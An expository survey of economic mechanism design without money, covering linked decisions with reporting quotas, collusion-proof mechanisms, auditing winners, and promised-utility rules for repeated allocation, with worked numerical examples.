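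Linking works because it gives each voter something to trade. Suppose Alice's values for two proposals are 2 and 1, while Bob's are −1 and −2. With separate votes, the coin tosses might result in rejecting the proposal Alice cares about most and adopting the one Bob most opposes. Both would prefer the reverse. With only one proposal, all Alice can offer in exchange for winning when she cares a lot is losing in situations that never arose. The planner also doesn't need to compare Alice's utility with Bob's, since each voter only weighs one proposal against another.

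The benefit of linking depends on how a voter's values vary across proposals. If Alice and Bob always value the second proposal the same way they value the first, linking does no better than separate votes. If each of them always cares strongly about exactly one of the two proposals, linking eliminates the errors.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem requires the target social choice function to be *ex ante Pareto efficient*. This means that, before anyone learns their values, no other social choice function would raise one agent's expected utility without lowering another's. For any such target, Jackson and Sonnenschein prove five results about the linking mechanism, with some adjustments described below:

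1. For every K, it has an equilibrium in which all agents are approximately truthful.
2. In these equilibria, the chance that the outcome differs from the target approaches zero on every copy as K grows.
3. An approximately truthful agent secures an average utility that approaches its target level, whatever the other agents do.
4. In every equilibrium, including any that are not truthful, each agent's average utility approaches its target level.
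5. The most that any member of a group can gain when the group deviates together from an equilibrium approaches zero.

The proof first uses the law of large numbers to show that the quota rarely forces agents to lie. If each night is equally likely to be worth 3 or 1 to a laboratory, it must misreport about 4 nights out of 100 on average, but only about 40 out of 10,000. More generally, the share of reports that must be false shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

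But an agent could meet its quota and still misreport its values on individual proposals. The second step of the proof uses efficiency to show that an agent can't gain this way. Suppose Alice could gain by shuffling her true values among some of the proposals. Bob's expected utility wouldn't change, because her reports would occur just as often as before and would still be independent of his values. The planner could therefore have built the same shuffle into the social choice function, making Alice better off without hurting Bob. That is impossible if the social choice function is efficient, so Alice can't gain by shuffling.

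An inefficient target removes this protection. Suppose only one laboratory uses the telescope, half its nights are worth 3 and half are worth 1, and the planner wants to give it the nights worth 1 and leave the telescope idle on the others. This target is inefficient because giving the laboratory the better nights instead would help it and hurt nobody. The laboratory averages 0.5 a night if it reports honestly, but if it swaps the two reports, it gets all the nights worth 3, averages 1.5, and still meets its quota exactly. The planner then gets the wrong outcome every night, however many nights there are.

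The quota also protects an honest agent from a dishonest one. Whatever Bob's strategy, he must report each value on a quarter of the proposals, and he can't tell which ones matter most to Alice. If she is approximately truthful and chooses at random where to place any lies the quota forces, Bob's reports on the proposals where she reports 2 will have the same mix as if he were honest. She can use this strategy without knowing anything about his values.

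In any equilibrium, Alice and Bob must therefore each get at least close to their target utility, since either could otherwise do better by reporting approximately truthfully. Neither can get much more, because the target is efficient and any gain for one would come at the other's expense. So even if the mechanism has several equilibria, each agent's utility is almost the same in all of them when K is large.

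### Bargaining over many items

Linking can also achieve efficient trade where money alone cannot. In an example from Jackson and Sonnenschein's longer draft, a seller values an item at 0 or 8 and a buyer values it at 10 or 2, with equal probability. They should trade unless the seller values the item at 8 and the buyer at 2, so efficient trade increases total value by (10 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 3.5 on average.

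Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, without an outside subsidy, no mechanism for this kind of bargaining can be incentive compatible, always produce efficient trade and leave both sides willing to take part. This holds even though the buyer can pay the seller.

Under efficient trade, a seller with a value of 8 sells half the time, so it must receive at least 4 on average to be willing to take part. A seller with a value of 0 could claim to have a value of 8, so it must also expect a gain of at least 4. A buyer with a value of 2 gets the item half the time and will pay at most 1 on average. A buyer with a value of 10 could imitate that buyer, getting 5 in value for a payment of 1, so it must expect a gain of at least 4. Sellers have a value of 0 half the time, and buyers have a value of 10 half the time, so the two sides together must expect a gain of at least 4, but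 trade creates only 3.5 on average.

A mechanism can avoid the problem by sometimes blocking trades that would create only a small gain. Jackson and Sonnenschein describe two versions, the better of which creates 3.33 units per item.

With many items, the seller must instead report a value of 0 on half of them and 8 on the other half, while the buyer reports 10 on half and 2 on the rest. The planner sets each price halfway between the reported values. An item reported at 0 always sells, at an average price of 3, while an item reported at 8 sells half the time, at a price of 9. If the seller swaps the reports on an item worth 0 and one worth 8, its total revenue stays the same, but it loses 4 because it parts with the item worth 8 every time instead of half the time. The seller therefore prefers to report honestly, and the gain from trade approaches 3.5 per item.

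*A note on linked bargaining*, by Zachary Cohn, improves on this by allowing a slightly richer set of reports. The loss from the incentive problem then falls exponentially with the number of items, rather than polynomially as in the original mechanism. Cohn's version also eliminates unwanted trades in the limit.

### Letting agents walk away

A quota can make an unlucky agent regret taking part. Suppose the seller values all ten of its items at 8. The quota requires it to report 0 on five of them, which will sell for an average of 3 each, a loss of 5 per item. It expects to gain only 0.5 on each of the other five, so it expects to lose 22.5 in total.

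Jackson and Sonnenschein let each side see the proposed outcome and then accept or reject the whole package. If either side rejects it, no items change hands. Both sides expect to gain 1.75 per item under the target, so the chance that either prefers to reject the package approaches zero as the number of items grows. This works for any efficient target that makes every agent strictly better off on average than not taking part. It also creates another equilibrium, in which both sides reject everything because each expects the other to, although an agent never does better by rejecting a package that benefits it.

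The planner can't let agents withdraw individual items. Suppose the seller's first five items are worth 8 to it and the last five are worth nothing. It could report 0 on the first five and 8 on the last five, then withdraw the first five, claiming that the quota had forced it to understate their value. It would earn an average of 4.5 on each of the last five, instead of 3 from honest reporting, which more than makes up for the 0.5 it would have expected to gain on each withdrawn item. Jackson and Sonnenschein call this *skimming*, and suggest it as a reason why sellers of bundled mortgages often don't let buyers choose only some of them.

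### Detecting collusion

With three or more agents, each agent can meet its own quota while coordinating its reports with others. Jackson and Sonnenschein's longer draft gives the example of neighbours deciding whether to build a series of projects, each costing 0.75. A project is worth 1 to each neighbour with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise. The neighbours build it if anyone reports a value of 1, and those who report 1 split the cost equally.

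Suppose six of seven neighbours always report 1 on the same two-thirds of the projects and 0 on the rest. The seventh, Carol, is honest about the remaining third, where she has to pay the whole cost of any project she wants. The neighbours build only 8/9 of the projects, although nearly all are worth building.

None of the six can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. If one of them moved a report of 1 to a project in the last third, their expected share of the cost would rise from about 0.11 to 0.5. In return, they would get an extra project only when Carol didn't want it, which happens a third of the time.

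To prevent this, Jackson and Sonnenschein have the planner check whether the reports look independent. For each agent and each value, the planner looks at the copies where the agent reported that value and compares the other agents' reports on those copies with the frequencies that honest reporting would produce. The six neighbours fail this check because whenever one reports 1, the other five do too, although each should do so only two-thirds of the time. The planner then replaces the suspicious reports with random ones that meet the quotas.

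The planner must discard reports from the smallest group that fails the test, since a larger group might include honest agents. The tolerance must also shrink as K grows, but slowly enough that honest agents almost never fail by chance.

The test is less reliable when agents' values are related. The planner can compare reports with the pattern it expects from related values, but being approximately truthful no longer guarantees an agent its target utility. Approximate truthfulness may also not be an exact equilibrium, and very different equilibria may exist.

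In *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, Csóka, Liu and colleagues make collusion unprofitable without having to detect it. In their basic version, an agent whose report lowers another agent's expected utility pays that agent money equal to the loss, while an agent whose report raises it collects the increase.

In *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, Csóka (2026) works through a case with three agents. A project is worth either 10 or −6 to each agent, with equal probability, and goes ahead if at least two report 10. Before anyone reports, each agent expects a value of 3.

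Suppose agent A reports −6. This lowers B's and C's expected utilities to 2.5 each, so A pays each of them 0.5. B then also reports −6, which stops the project. C's expected utility falls from 2.5 to zero, so B pays C 2.5. A's expected utility rises from −1.5 to zero, so A pays B 1.5. C's report can no longer change anything, and C ends up with 3 from the two payments. In general, an honest agent is guaranteed an average utility of 3 over its own possible values, whatever the others report. The three guarantees add up to 9, which is the most the three agents can expect in total, so colluding agents cannot raise their total expected utility while the others are honest.

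*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) shows how this works without money when the agents face many rounds. The planner records the payments in an account for each pair of agents and excludes an agent from all remaining rounds if its debt exceeds a fixed limit. An honest agent's reports add zero to its accounts on average, so it is unlikely to reach a limit that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

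The debts that others never repay still reduce what an honest agent can guarantee itself. In Csóka's example, three agents compete for an item each round, and one agent's value for the item is spread evenly between 2 and 14. Over 10,000 rounds, that agent can guarantee itself a total of about 27,200, compared with about 36,700 if the agents could use money. Over a million rounds, the shortfall falls to about 4%. Csóka expects that better techniques could make it much smaller.

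### The 2022 correction

*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the definition of approximate truthfulness. Under the original theorem, there was an equilibrium in which agents lied on as few copies of the decision problem as possible. But the proof showed only that agents never shuffle their true values among a set of copies. Agents who meet that condition may still lie more often than necessary.

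Their counterexample has one agent, three copies and three equally likely types, A, B and C. Type A's favourite outcome is a, type B's is b and type C's is c, and the planner wants to choose the agent's favourite. The agent must report each type once, but its true types on the three copies happen to be A, A and B.

Suppose the agent gets 1 from its favourite outcome and 0 from any other, except that type A gets −10 from outcome c. If the agent reports A, C and B, it lies only once. It gets its favourite outcome on the first and last copies but outcome c on the second, for a total of 1 − 10 + 1 = −8. If it reports A, B and C instead, it lies twice but gets 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. It therefore prefers to lie twice, because this moves the report of C to a copy where it does less harm.

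All five parts of the theorem still hold with the looser definition because the number of extra lies is limited. Ball and colleagues prove that if there are m possible values, an agent that never shuffles its true values lies at most m − 1 times as often as the quota requires. In the telescope example, m is 2, so the original definition was already correct. In the voting example, m is 4, so a voter might lie up to three times as often as necessary. The share of necessary lies approaches zero as K grows, so three times that share does too.

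### Knowing every value in advance

Jackson and Sonnenschein also consider decisions that arise over time. Agents report on each copy when it comes up, and once they have used up their quota for a value, they can't report it again. An agent can report truthfully until it has no quota left for its true value, then choose whichever remaining report serves it best. To do this, it needs to know only its values so far. If K is large enough and δ is then close enough to 1, every equilibrium gives each agent an average utility close to its target or higher. Less patient agents may prefer to use up their strongest reports early.

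This result is about the agents' utilities and does not show that they report truthfully in each round. The approximately truthful equilibrium in the main theorem assumes that every agent knows all K of its values before making any reports. A laboratory that learns the value of each night only at dusk would have to decide whether to report a 3 without knowing how many good nights remained.

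## Quotas with few decisions or a wrongly estimated population

A grading curve is a quota on an instructor's reports, and it is unjust when most of the class deserves an A. This can happen by chance, especially in a small class. It can also happen because the university has misjudged its students in general, in which case a larger class doesn't help. The linking theorem avoids both problems by assuming that the number of decisions grows without limit and that the planner knows exactly how often each value occurs. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) calculates how large the errors are without those assumptions.

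They count wrong decisions, whereas Jackson and Sonnenschein were mainly concerned with the agents' utility. Counting wrong decisions suits a planner with aims of its own, such as a university that wants accurate grades from instructors who would rather give generous ones. Their version of the quota also lets an agent split a report between values by giving each a probability, and the planner then draws one of the values at random. For example, a laboratory with 53 nights worth 3 and a quota of 50 can report 3 with probability 50/53 on each of those nights.

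### How one forced lie causes others

Suppose a regulator wants each patient to get dose 1, 2 or 3, according to need. The doctor would prefer to give every patient one level more, and the doctor's loss is the square of the difference between the dose given and the preferred dose. Without a quota, the doctor would overstate most patients' needs. The regulator expects the three levels of need to be equally common, so it requires the doctor to report each equally often.

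If three patients need 1, 2 and 3, honest reports cost the doctor 3 units and any rearrangement costs at least 5. But suppose the patients need 1, 1 and 2. The doctor must still report a 3 for somebody, and one lie would be enough:

| Patient's need | Dose the doctor prefers | Dose with one lie (doctor's loss) | Dose with two lies (doctor's loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (1) | 2 (0) |
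| 2 | 3 | 2 (1) | 3 (0) |
| Total loss | | 3 | 1 |

The doctor prefers to lie twice. Dose 3 does the doctor most good on the patient who needs 2, which leaves a report of 2 to use up on a patient who needs 1. Ball and Kattwinkel call this a *cascade of lies*. With ten dose levels, a single missing 10 could set off nine lies. (Two small overdoses may well be better for the patients than one large one, but a count of wrong decisions treats them alike.)

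Ball and Kattwinkel bound the length of a cascade using *optimal transport*, the mathematics of rearranging piles of material with the least effort. The piles are the shares of patients with each true need, and the quota fixes the new arrangement. Reporting a need of 1 as 2 moves a patient from the first pile to the second, and the effort is the utility the doctor loses. Let d be the smallest share of patients the doctor has to move, which is 1/3 in the example.

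Each cascade starts at a need that is too common for the quota and ends at one that is too rare. If it passed through the same need twice, part of it would form a loop, in which the doctor merely shuffles true needs among patients. For the rules considered here, such a shuffle never benefits the doctor, so we can cut out the loop and leave the doctor no worse off. A cascade without loops visits each of the m possible values at most once and therefore has at most m − 1 steps. All the cascades together start from a share d of the patients, so

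share of wrong decisions ≤ (m − 1) × d.

With several agents, the planner adds up this quantity across them. The factor m − 1 also appeared in the 2022 correction to the linking theorem.

### How large the errors are

For a planner who knows the population, d comes only from luck and shrinks as decisions accumulate. Averaging over that luck, Ball and Kattwinkel guarantee that with K decisions and one agent, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most

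(m − 1)^(3/2) / (2√K).

A doctor who chooses among three drugs for 200 patients will therefore prescribe wrongly for at most 10% of them on average. For a laboratory with two possible values and 100 nights, the formula gives a limit of five false reports, which is close to the true average of about four. No formula of this kind could lower the limit by a factor of more than about 1.25.

The number of possible values matters more than the number of decisions. A 10% guarantee takes 25 decisions with two values, 200 with three and 1,600 with five. A curve with five grades in a class of 100 has a weaker guarantee of 40%. The number of possible raw marks doesn't matter, because with one agent and a rule that doesn't randomize, m can be the number of different outcomes, here the grades.

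When the planner has misjudged the population, more decisions don't remove the error. Ball and Kattwinkel consider a doctor who has many patients and a quota that understates the need for medication by one percentage point, and find that less than 2% of patients get the wrong treatment. The formula gives a limit of 1% if the only choice is whether to medicate and 2% if there are three drugs, plus any error due to chance. The same calculation applies when a regulator imposes one quota on every doctor for simplicity or fairness. With three drugs to choose from, a doctor whose patients differ from the average by ten percentage points could then treat up to 20% of them wrongly.

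No mechanism without money can improve the factor m − 1, as the doctor's example shows. A mechanism with a guarantee proportional to d must make no errors when d is zero, so a doctor whose patients need doses 1, 2 and 3 gets exactly those doses. A doctor whose patients need 1, 1 and 2 can get the same doses by imitating the first doctor, and loses only 1 unit. But this second doctor also loses 1 unit for every patient treated correctly, because the correct dose is one level below what the doctor prefers. To leave the second doctor with no reason to imitate the first, the mechanism can therefore treat at most one of the three patients correctly on average. At least two decisions are then wrong on average, which is again (m − 1) × d.

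With money, the regulator could charge the doctor 2 units per dose level. Overstating a patient's need by one level would then gain the doctor 1 unit but cost 2, while understating it by one level would save 2 but lose 3. The doctor would therefore be honest about each patient separately, however unusual the patients were. In a later version of their paper, Ball and Kattwinkel corrected their 2024 claim that even money could not improve the guarantee.

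### The rules that quotas can approximate

The argument about loops works only if shuffling true values never benefits the agent. Checking pairs of values is not enough. Suppose a laboratory has three equally common kinds of night, A, B and C, and the planner wants it to use instrument a on the first kind, b on the second and c on the third. The laboratory values the instruments as follows:

| Kind of night | Instrument a | Instrument b | Instrument c |
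|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If the laboratory swaps its reports on a night of kind A and one of kind B, it gets 3 + 0 = 3 instead of 2 + 2 = 4. The other two swaps are just as bad. But if it reports A as B, B as C and C as A, it gets 9 instead of 6, and a quota can't stop this because the laboratory still reports each kind equally often.

A social choice function is *cyclically monotone* if an agent cannot gain from any such cycle of misreports. For every list of different values v₁, v₂, …, v_L, the agent's total utility from reporting each one truthfully must be at least its total from reporting v₁ as v₂, v₂ as v₃, and so on, with v_L reported as v₁. When there are several agents, each agent's utility is averaged over the others' truthful reports. The planner's rule for the instruments is not cyclically monotone, but the regulator's rule for doses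 is.

In the private-value settings discussed here, every efficient rule passes too, which is why the linking theorem works. Many inefficient rules also pass. The linking theorem doesn't cover the regulator's rule, because the theorem counts only the doctor's utility and the doctor would be better off with higher doses.

Rochet proved in 1987 that cyclical monotonicity is also the necessary and sufficient condition for payments to make truthful reporting best under a rule for a single decision. Matsushima, Miyazaki and Yagi (2010), in *Role of Linking Mechanisms in Multitask Agency with Hidden Information*, show that quotas on many decisions can approximate the same set of rules. They study an employer who delegates many similar tasks to one employee, and compare a quota with a wage that depends on each report.

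Wage schemes and quotas deter the same lies. If an employee reports some value more often than it occurs, a well-designed wage scheme lowers the employee's expected wage, and a quota forbids the excess reports. If the employee only permutes the values, each report still occurs as often as it should, so the expected wage doesn't change and the quota is satisfied. Neither method can deter this lie. The employee gains from it only if the permutation would be beneficial without any wage incentive, which cyclical monotonicity rules out.

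The quota helps the employer because it works with a flat wage. When wages can't fall below some minimum, paying for honesty task by task usually means paying the employee more than the job requires. Matsushima and colleagues extend their result to several agents, but only for approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Ball and Kattwinkel prove the multi-agent result for exact equilibria. They also show that adding payments to linked decisions doesn't let a planner approximate any more rules.

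To set a price for each dose level, the regulator must know how strongly the doctor favours high doses, but needs to know nothing about the patients. A quota instead requires the regulator to know how common each need is, but not how strong the doctor's bias is, provided the rule stays cyclically monotone. Ball and Kattwinkel describe prices and quotas as mathematical duals, since the payment attached to a report corresponds to what the agent would gain if the quota on that report were slightly looser.

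The equivalence weakens when agents learn their values one at a time. In Ball and Kattwinkel's example, an agent has m equally likely values and cares about the outcome only when it has the first of them. With any other value, it makes whichever report saves its best outcomes for later. At least 1 − 2/m of the decisions are therefore wrong, or 80% with ten values, however patient the agent is. The rule is cyclically monotone, but only because the agent is indifferent between so many outcomes. If every cycle that changes the outcome makes the agent strictly worse off, a quota spread over time approximates the rule as δ approaches 1, though the convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

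### What agents know about each other

In these results, honest or nearly honest reporting has to be best only on average, so an agent that knew the others' reports might want to change its own. Suppose Alice and Bob vote on two proposals under the rule that each voter marks one as mattering strongly and the other mildly. Alice supports both and cares more about the first. If she learns that Bob strongly supports the first and mildly opposes the second, she does better by putting her strong mark on the second. The first will still pass, and the second will pass for certain instead of going to a coin toss.

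*Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions*, by Rafael Hortala-Vallve, shows that linking achieves very little if honesty must remain best even after an agent learns everyone's values. With any finite number of yes-or-no decisions and no restriction on voters' preferences, a mechanism that respects unanimous wishes can't respond to how strongly anyone feels, so voters could do as well with separate votes. This doesn't contradict the linking theorem, which uses a different standard of honesty, but it means that linking depends on voters' uncertainty about each other's ballots.

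Many forms of that uncertainty do no harm. Suppose Alice and Bob each vote left, centre or right on a series of issues. A left vote and a right vote together give the centre, as do two centre votes, while a left or right vote beats a centre vote. Alice wants the centre on some issue. If she thinks Bob is equally likely to vote each way, any vote, honest or not, gives her the centre with probability 1/3. If she comes to think that he votes right 40% of the time and centre only 30%, she does better by voting left, since that gives her the centre whenever he votes right.

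Now suppose that each voter must vote left on a third of the issues, centre on a third and right on a third. Alice may believe that Bob leans heavily to the right, but she knows that he must vote left or centre on two-thirds of the issues. Her best vote depends on how he votes, and the quota fixes how many votes of each kind he casts, so her opinion of his true preferences no longer matters. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that their limit on wrong decisions holds for a wide range of beliefs, including mistaken ones and beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

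Each agent must regard the others' values as independent of one another and must have no idea which decisions another agent values highly. Suppose laboratory A values three nights at 2, 3 and 4, and knows that laboratory B values them at 3, 4 and 2. The quotas require each laboratory to report 2, 3 and 4 once each. If both report honestly, A gets only the last night, worth 4. If A copies B's reports, every night is a tie and A expects half of its total value of 9, or 4.5. Unlike quotas, ordinary voting copes with a misjudged population but not with misjudged beliefs.

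### Auditing the winners

A planner unsure of the population might loosen the quota, for instance by letting a laboratory report a value of 3 on anywhere from 50% to 60% of nights. The laboratory would then report it on 60%. The planner might instead promise to ignore the reports when making some of the decisions, and use those reports only to set a quota for the rest. But the laboratory would exaggerate in those reports to get a more generous quota. Ball and Kattwinkel show that with a single agent no mechanism avoids this problem. If a mechanism worked both for laboratories with 50% good nights and for those with 60%, the first kind could imitate the second and get more nights. The only exceptions are rules that always give the agent its favourite outcome, which need no quota.

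A planner that can compare agents known to have the same distribution of values has some evidence about who is lying. Otherwise, it needs information from outside the reports. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that can sometimes audit the agent that has just won the item, for instance by examining how a food bank used a delivery. The audit reveals the item's true value to the winner, on a scale from 0 to 1. By then the planner cannot take the item back, so it can punish a lie only by withholding future allocations. The planner knows nothing about how values are distributed, although the agents know each other's distributions.

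In the simplest version, the highest report wins, the planner audits each winner with a fixed probability p, and any agent caught in a false report is permanently excluded. An agent that exaggerates gains at most 1 unit now and loses all its future utility with probability p. Honesty is therefore best for any agent that expects more than 1/p units from the remaining rounds. An agent that expects less may lie, but it can distort little of what remains. Dai and colleagues prove that with n agents and T rounds, the total welfare loss is at most n(n − 1)/p in every equilibrium. The planner carries out pT audits on average.

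A fixed rate wastes audits early on, when agents have so much to lose that a tiny risk would deter them, and it is too low near the end. The main mechanism, AdaAudit, sets the probability of auditing a winner at

4(1 + n²) / (remaining rounds × the agent's winning frequency × c),

or at 1 if that is smaller. Here c is a minimum value, and the planner leaves the item unallocated if nobody reports at least that much. An agent that rarely wins has less to lose from exclusion, so the planner audits more of its wins. The two effects cancel, and the expected number of audits per agent in a round depends only on how many rounds remain. Adding up 1/(remaining rounds) over the whole run gives a total that grows with the logarithm of T.

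The planner must estimate the winning frequencies from reports that agents may have distorted. It audits every win by an agent until it has an estimate for that agent. It then announces the estimate and asks all the agents whether it is biased. If any agent objects, the planner continues auditing and estimating. Dai and colleagues prove that agents have an interest in flagging biased estimates.

AdaAudit has an equilibrium in which the total welfare lost is at most n², however long the run, with a number of audits of order n³ log T / c. For two agents who each win half the time, with c = 0.5 and accurate estimates, the formulas give:

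| | Fixed 5% audits | AdaAudit |
|---|---|---|
| Most welfare lost over the whole run | 40 | 4 |
| Audits in 10,000 rounds | 500 | about 470 |
| Audits in 1,000,000 rounds | 50,000 | about 835 |

The last column leaves out audits made during estimation, so over 10,000 rounds the gain may be only in welfare. AdaAudit also needs a more favourable condition, that at least one agent always values the item at c or more. Its proof shows that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't rule out bad ones, whereas the result for fixed audits covers every equilibrium.

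Dai and colleagues prove that no mechanism can keep the loss below an amount proportional to n. They also prove that a planner who wants the loss to grow more slowly than about √T must carry out at least a constant number of audits on average. It remains unknown where between a constant and log T the required number of audits lies. AdaAudit can be adapted to audits that are noisy or that agents can partly distort.

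## Promises of future allocation as payment

A planner who relies on a quota may reward honesty more generously than necessary. Guo and Hörner show this with one agent and two rounds. In each round, a unit of a good is worth either 3 or 1 to the agent, with equal probability, and costs the planner 2.25 to supply. The planner's payoff is the agent's value minus this cost, so the planner wants to supply a unit only when it is worth 3. With a quota of one unit, the agent takes it in the first round if it is worth 3 and otherwise waits for the second round, when it is worth 2 on average. The planner's expected payoff is 1/2 × 0.75 − 1/2 × 0.25 = 0.25.

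An agent with a value of 1 would accept less for waiting, because a 50% chance of tomorrow's unit is worth 1 to it, as much as today's unit. If the planner offers only that 50% chance, the agent still has no reason to lie, and the planner's expected payoff rises to 0.3125.

With only two values and no discounting, an agent under a quota loses nothing by not knowing its future values, as Guo and Hörner noted in 2015. It can take every high-value unit and skip the others until its quota covers all the remaining rounds, which is as well as it could do if it knew every value in advance. But the quota fixes the total number of units regardless of how many turn out to be worth supplying. To do better over many rounds, the planner has to work out after each report how much future allocation to add or take away.

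### Keeping account of what the planner owes

The standard way to solve this problem is to track the agent's promised utility over time. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, used this method to study contracts between a principal and an agent who both discount the future. They showed that it reduces a problem with infinitely many rounds to one about a single round. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Income Fluctuations and Asymmetric Information*, applied it to insurance for people whose incomes nobody else can observe.

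The planner needs to track only one number, the amount it owes the agent, because the agent's values are independent across rounds. Past rounds don't change the probabilities of future values, so the planner faces the same problem after any two histories that leave it owing the same amount. Any plan it could use after one would work equally well after the other.

In each round, the planner chooses, for every possible report, the chance of supplying the good now and the promise to carry into the next round. These choices must make truthful reporting best for the agent. They must also keep the existing promise, so the agent's expected utility now and the expected new promise must together be worth what the planner had promised. The planner must be able to deliver each new promise through later allocations alone.

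The absence of money matters for the last requirement. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, developed a way to check it for players who have no planner and can reward each other only through future play. They call a set of promises *self-generating* if the players can deliver each promise through some current behaviour followed by promises from the same set.

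*Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 2. The promises 0 and 1 form a self-generating set if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. The players deliver a promise of 0 by defecting now and promising 0 again, and a promise of 1 by cooperating now and promising 1 if both cooperate and 0 otherwise. A player who deviates from a promise of 1 by defecting gets 2 once and nothing afterwards, a discounted average of 2(1 − δ) a round, which is at most 1 when δ is at least 1/2.

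A planner that can commit has an easier task, because it can keep any promise between no future units and all of them by randomising between the two.

### The best rule for a single agent

Guo and Hörner find the best rule for one agent whose value for the good in each round is either high (h) or low (l). The supply cost c lies between the two values, so the planner wants to supply the good only when the value is high, but the agent always wants it. They give the example of a hospital patient who always enjoys a nurse's visit, though only an urgent visit is worth the nurse's time.

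In their numerical example, the high value is 0.6, the low value is 0.4, the cost is 0.5 and δ is 0.95. The chance q of a high value is 0.6, so the average value μ is 0.52. If values were public, the planner would supply the good only in high-value rounds, earning 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 a round and giving the agent 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Without reports, the planner's best option would be to always supply the good, earning 0.02 a round. Promises, also averages per round, can range from 0 to 0.52.

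The planner prefers to deliver utility in high-value rounds. Supplying a unit in a high-value round gives the agent 0.6 and the planner 0.1, which is 1/6 of the agent's utility. Supplying one in a low-value round gives the agent 0.4 and loses the planner 0.1, which is 1/4 of the agent's utility. Let W(U) be the planner's highest expected payoff when it owes the agent utility U. A small increase in U can therefore raise W by at most 1/6 of that increase, or lower it by at most 1/4 of it.

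The planner should therefore supply the good after a high report and withhold it after a low one for as long as its promises allow. Supplying it after a high report raises the planner's current expected payoff by 0.06 and gives the agent an expected 0.36, which reduces the planner's future promises by the same amount. At 1/6 per unit, that reduction lowers the planner's future payoff by at most 0.06, so the planner never loses by supplying the good immediately. Supplying it after a low report lowers the planner's current expected payoff by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and reduces future promises by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. At 1/4 per unit, that reduction raises the planner's future payoff by at most 0.04, so the planner never gains.

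The limits on what the planner can promise affect the allocation only near the two ends of the range. If the planner owes the agent less than 0.026, supplying the good for certain after a high report would give the agent too much, so the planner supplies it with a smaller probability and owes nothing afterward. If the planner owes more than 0.50, even promising every future unit after a low report would be too little, so the planner must sometimes supply the good in that round as well.

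Next, the planner must decide how far apart to set the two new promises. As in the telescope example, the promise after a low report must be higher, and the difference must fall within a range. Here the range is from 0.05 × 0.4/0.95 (about 0.021) to 0.05 × 0.6/0.95 (about 0.032).

The planner should choose the smallest difference between promises that keeps reports truthful, which leaves the low-value agent indifferent between the two reports. If the planner did better on average with a larger and a smaller promise than with one in the middle, it could replace the middle promise with a coin toss between the other two, and the agent, who cares only about averages, would accept. W(U) already includes any gain from such a coin toss, so spreading the promises further apart cannot raise the planner's payoff.

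This indifference also determines the new promises. A low-value agent loses nothing by reporting a high value, so an agent that reported a high value whatever the truth would do just as well as an honest one. It would get the current unit, worth μ on average, and then the promise Uₕ that follows a high report. The old promise U must therefore equal (1 − δ)μ + δUₕ, which gives

Uₕ = (U − (1 − δ)μ) / δ.

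An agent that always reported a low value would get no unit now, followed by the promise Uₗ. With a low value it would do as well as an honest agent, but with a high value it would do worse by h − l in the current round. Hence U equals (1 − δ)q(h − l) + δUₗ, and

Uₗ = (U − (1 − δ)q(h − l)) / δ.

Suppose the planner owes 0.30. The formulas give a new promise of about 0.288 after a high report and 0.309 after a low one:

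| Report | Good supplied now? | New promise | Total for an agent with value 0.6 | Total for an agent with value 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 0.288 | 0.304 | 0.294 |
| Low | No | 0.309 | 0.294 | 0.294 |

An honest agent expects 0.6 × 0.304 + 0.4 × 0.294 = 0.30, so the planner keeps its promise.

In their 2015 version, Guo and Hörner describe the same rule as a budget. Each round, the planner subtracts 0.006 from the agent's balance and another 0.02 if the agent takes the unit, then adds interest of about 5.3% to what remains. An agent that starts with 0.30 and takes the unit has 0.274 left, which grows to 0.288.

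At a balance of 0.12, the interest just covers the fixed charge. Below that, the balance falls even when the agent takes nothing. An honest agent's balance tends to move away from 0.36, falling when it is below and rising when it is above. Seventeen high reports in a row would reduce a balance of 0.30 to zero, and 16 low reports in a row would raise it to the maximum of 0.52.

### Cut off or served for ever

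The planner eventually stops responding to the agent's reports, and from then on it either supplies the good in every round or never supplies it. Guo and Hörner call this *polarization*. They note a similar result in work on organisations by Jin Li, Niko Matouschek and Michael Powell, where an agent's power ends up either restricted or entrenched.

The odds of the two endings come from W′(U), the change in the planner's payoff per unit of extra promise. Suppose the planner owes slightly more today. By the two formulas, both possible promises for tomorrow rise by 1/δ times as much. Tomorrow's payoff has weight δ, so the two factors cancel:

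W′(U) = q W′(Uₕ) + (1 − q) W′(Uₗ).

The expected value of W′ tomorrow is therefore its value today. A quantity with this property is a *martingale*, and a martingale that stays between fixed limits must eventually approach a single value. Between promises of 0.12 and 0.52, each report moves the promise, and W′ falls steadily as the promise rises, so W′ can't settle there. The promise must therefore leave this range. At 0.52, the planner owes the agent every future unit. Below 0.12, either report lowers the promise, so it falls to zero.

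The planner chooses the starting promise that maximises W, where W′ is zero. Since W′ is a martingale, its average over the two endings must also be zero. W′ is 1/6 when the promise reaches zero and −1/4 when it reaches 0.52, so

0 = 1/6 × P(cut off) − 1/4 × P(served for ever).

The agent is therefore 1.5 times as likely to be cut off as to be served for ever, which gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In general, the ratio is

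P(cut off) / P(served for ever) = ((c − l)/l) / ((h − c)/h).

Neither δ nor q appears in this ratio. More patience makes each change in the promise smaller, so the ending comes later, but the odds stay the same. The cost affects the odds because a planner with a higher cost starts with a smaller promise. With a cost of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the agent would be cut off 82% of the time, and with a cost of 0.45, a third of the time.

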